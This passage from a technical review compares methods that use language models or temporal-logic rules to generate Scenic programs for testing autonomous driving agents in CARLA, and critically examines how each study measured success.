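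The experts scored only the reports that the researchers had classed as easy. For most reports of medium difficulty, CARLA had no suitable map. The hard reports involved manoeuvres such as overtaking, which the model first had to break down into accelerating, changing lanes, passing and returning. The near-accident programs in ScenicRules, generated with this approach and a newer model, still needed corrections by hand.

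### Assembling programs from tested parts

Zhang and colleagues built a system that assembles Scenic programs from stored snippets instead of writing new code for each description. They observed that a Scenic program for CARLA usually has four parts: fixed settings, the other road user's behaviour, the road layout, and the starting positions relative to the ego. They took examples of the last three from Scenic's repository, had GPT-4 write more, and checked and corrected each snippet by hand. A language model splits each new description into the same three parts. For each part, the system retrieves the snippet with the most similar stored description, then joins the snippets into a program.

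A search then looks for parameter values that make driving agents crash. It runs 50 simulations for each description and route. After every ten, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the parameter values that led to collisions, and draws the next values between μ − σ and μ + σ. This narrows the range even when a parameter has no effect on collisions. For example, if another car's speed varies between 0 and 10 m/s and collisions occur equally often at every speed, μ is 5 m/s and σ is 2.9 m/s, so the next speeds lie between 2.1 and 7.9 m/s and the tests no longer include crashes with slower or faster cars.

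For each description and route, the system kept two simulations that ended in a collision, choosing those in which a stand-in agent drove worst. Three agents trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 83.1% of the selected scenes on average, compared with 67.6% for the best of four other methods. Neither figure estimates how often the agents crash in general, because the scenes were the worst of many. The agents were also easy to make crash, because they observed only the distance to the next point on the route, their forward speed, their turning speed and a signal for a vehicle ahead. They may have had no way to notice a cyclist coming from the side.

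Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the stand-in agent on scenes from eight routes and tested it on scenes from two others. Its collision rate fell from 55.9% to 4.3%, compared with 13.5% after training on scenes from the best alternative. Its overall driving score also rose, so it did not avoid crashes just by standing still. But about a fifth of the test scenes came from ChatScene's own programs, which is enough to account for the whole 9-point gap if the other agents did badly on those scenes. The researchers also evaluated the agents every 50 epochs and reported the best result, which makes every method look better than it is if they used the test scenes to choose that result. They trained a separate agent for each of eight traffic situations, so the result does not show that one agent can learn all of them.

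A fixed collection of snippets works less well on descriptions it was not built for. Gao and colleagues ran ChatScene on 123 descriptions they took from the CARLA Leaderboard (a public driving test), NHTSA crash data, and United Nations vehicle regulations. Only 37 of the programs ran. In those 37, the moving road users scored 7.5% for agreement with the description, so nearly all of them simulated something other than what was described.

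### Writing one part at a time

Chat2Scenic also divides the program into parts but lets the model write new code for each. The user describes a situation in a chat window and can correct the system's interpretation before the model writes any code. The model then writes the road layout, the ego, every other object and the ending conditions, in that order. Each prompt contains the three most similar snippets from Scenic's official examples and the code written so far, so that new parts can refer to existing names.

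All the methods in the next table used Gemini 3 Flash. NL2Scenic, an earlier system, retrieves complete example programs and writes each new program in one piece. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Method | Programs that ran, of 123 | Match, among those that ran | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples in the prompt | 5 (4.1%) | 88.9% | 3.6% |
| NL2Scenic | 20 (16.3%) | 66.8% | 10.9% |
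| ChatScene | 37 (30.1%) | 36.7% | 11.0% |
| Chat2Scenic | 94 (76.4%) | 76.1% | 58.2% |

Gao and colleagues call the second column the compilation success rate, but they count a program only if the simulator executes it. Their 76% is therefore based on a stricter criterion than the 90% that Elmaaroufi and colleagues report. The two systems also worked from different descriptions.

A matching score computed only on programs that run means little by itself. In the first row, for example, five programs ran, probably those for the simplest descriptions, and they matched better than Chat2Scenic's 94.

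Example code helped most. With instructions and step-by-step reasoning but no examples, 13.0% of the programs ran. Fixed examples raised this to 54.5%, and retrieved snippets raised it to 76.4%. Adding passages from Scenic's documentation lowered it to 56.9%. The language model mattered as much as the method. The same prompts gave 60.2% with Gemini 3 Pro, at most 15.4% with the DeepSeek and Qwen models accessed as services, and at most 1.6% with five smaller open models. The researchers compared the prompt variants on Gemini 3 Flash, so the prompts may suit that model best.

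Some failures may also come from a change in syntax between Scenic versions. The tests used Scenic 3.1, but the program printed in the ChatScene paper uses the older syntax, without `new`. A model that learned from old programs would keep omitting `new`. Chat2Scenic does not yet return simulator errors to the model, but Gao and colleagues plan to add this.

### Limiting what the model may write

One way to avoid faulty generated code is to have the language model fill in a form instead of writing code. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, had GPT-4o mini do this from the summary and sketch in a crash report. The form, which is the extended language of the title, has fields for the weather, the road, the vehicles and the traffic rule that was broken, and most fields accept only listed values. The model then compares its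 answers with the report and revises them. An ordinary program inserts the result into a Scenic template for a straight road, a curve, a crossroads or a T-junction.

The template keeps the syntax correct but restricts what a scenario can contain. The published grammar lists only cars and trucks, so it cannot represent the pedestrian in the earlier example. Fixed defaults replace missing details. If the report omits a vehicle's speed, the speed is set to about 10 m/s. A vehicle whose direction is unknown drives towards the ego, which Safa and colleagues chose as the most dangerous case. As a result, a scenario generated from an incomplete report can include a head-on encounter that did not happen.

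For 50 crashes, the researchers compared the completed forms with forms that people had filled in. Agreement was 100% for weather and road layout, and 97% to 98% for vehicles and broken rules. This tests how well the model reads a report, before any Scenic program exists. To test the programs, two assessors rated 20 simulated samples that the researchers considered representative, out of 2,000 variations per scenario. For two of the road types, more than 80% of the ratings were a full match. Safa and colleagues argue that such studies should report how closely the assessors agree. They describe the agreement as high, but the only figure they give, 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect, comes from an earlier study of a different tool.

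*STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) generates tests from traffic rules in temporal logic, without a language model. A rule such as "if another vehicle reaches the stop sign first, the ego must let it go" has a condition and an obligation, and a test is useful only if the condition comes true. STADA lists the distinct ways in which that can happen, builds a Scenic scene for each and plans paths for all the vehicles. Each relation in the condition becomes a line of Scenic, so "near" becomes a requirement that the distance is more than 10 m and at most 16 m. During the run, STADA adjusts the other vehicles' speeds to keep them close to the ego.

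Saha and colleagues used ScenicNL as a baseline, running it with GPT-4 and giving it a handwritten description of each rule and three example programs. It produced code that compiled for three of the eight rules, far below the 90% in the original study. However, eight rules are a small sample, and they prompted the system only once for each.

They then checked by computer whether each recorded run met its rule's condition. Of 15 possible situations, STADA produced 12 with each of two driving agents. ScenicNL produced two with one agent and one with the other. Placing vehicles at random, with ten times as many as STADA used, produced five. ScenicNL's programs for the stop-sign rule compiled and ran but never tested it, because ScenicNL repeatedly chose arbitrary junctions and most junctions in CARLA have traffic lights.

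Whether a run matches the specified situation can also depend on the system under test. No method produced the situation in which the ego vehicle overtakes in the opposite lane. STADA planned the path, but the driving agents had not learned this manoeuvre and stayed behind the other vehicle.

Formal descriptions can also be wrong. One rule required two vehicles to be away from a junction at one time step and both at it in the next, and no run satisfied it. When Saha and colleagues replaced "next" with "eventually", STADA produced the situation with both agents. The fastest change from both vehicles being away from the junction to both being at it took 0.15 seconds.

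### Who judged the match

The headline figures of these studies measure different things:

| Study | Headline figure | What it counts | Judge of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmaaroufi and colleagues | 90% | programs that compile | Scenic experts, easy reports only |
| Zhang and colleagues | 83.1% | runs that end in a collision | not part of this figure |
| Gao and colleagues | 76.4% | programs that run | human evaluation of road, signs, temporary changes, objects and weather |
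| Safa and colleagues | 99% | correct fields in a form | handwritten reference forms |
| Saha and colleagues | 80% | situations that occurred at least once | automatic check of recorded runs |

People can notice any kind of mismatch, but they look at few scenes, so they can miss an error that appears in only some runs, as in the program with the pedestrian. An automatic check covers every run but tests only what its formula mentions. Saha and colleagues' check would detect a car on the wrong side of the ego if the rule refers to the side, but would not detect the wrong weather if the rule doesn't mention weather.

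Neither kind of judge examined the probability distributions. For the collision with the Cruise car, the language model gave the cyclist a speed of `Normal(10, 1)`. The report did not describe how the cyclist had been riding, so the speed is a guess. The distribution puts about 95% of the cyclists between 8 and 12 m/s, or 29 to 43 km/h, which is fast for a city street. The experts gave credit for using distributions, but their scoring criteria did not include whether the values were realistic.
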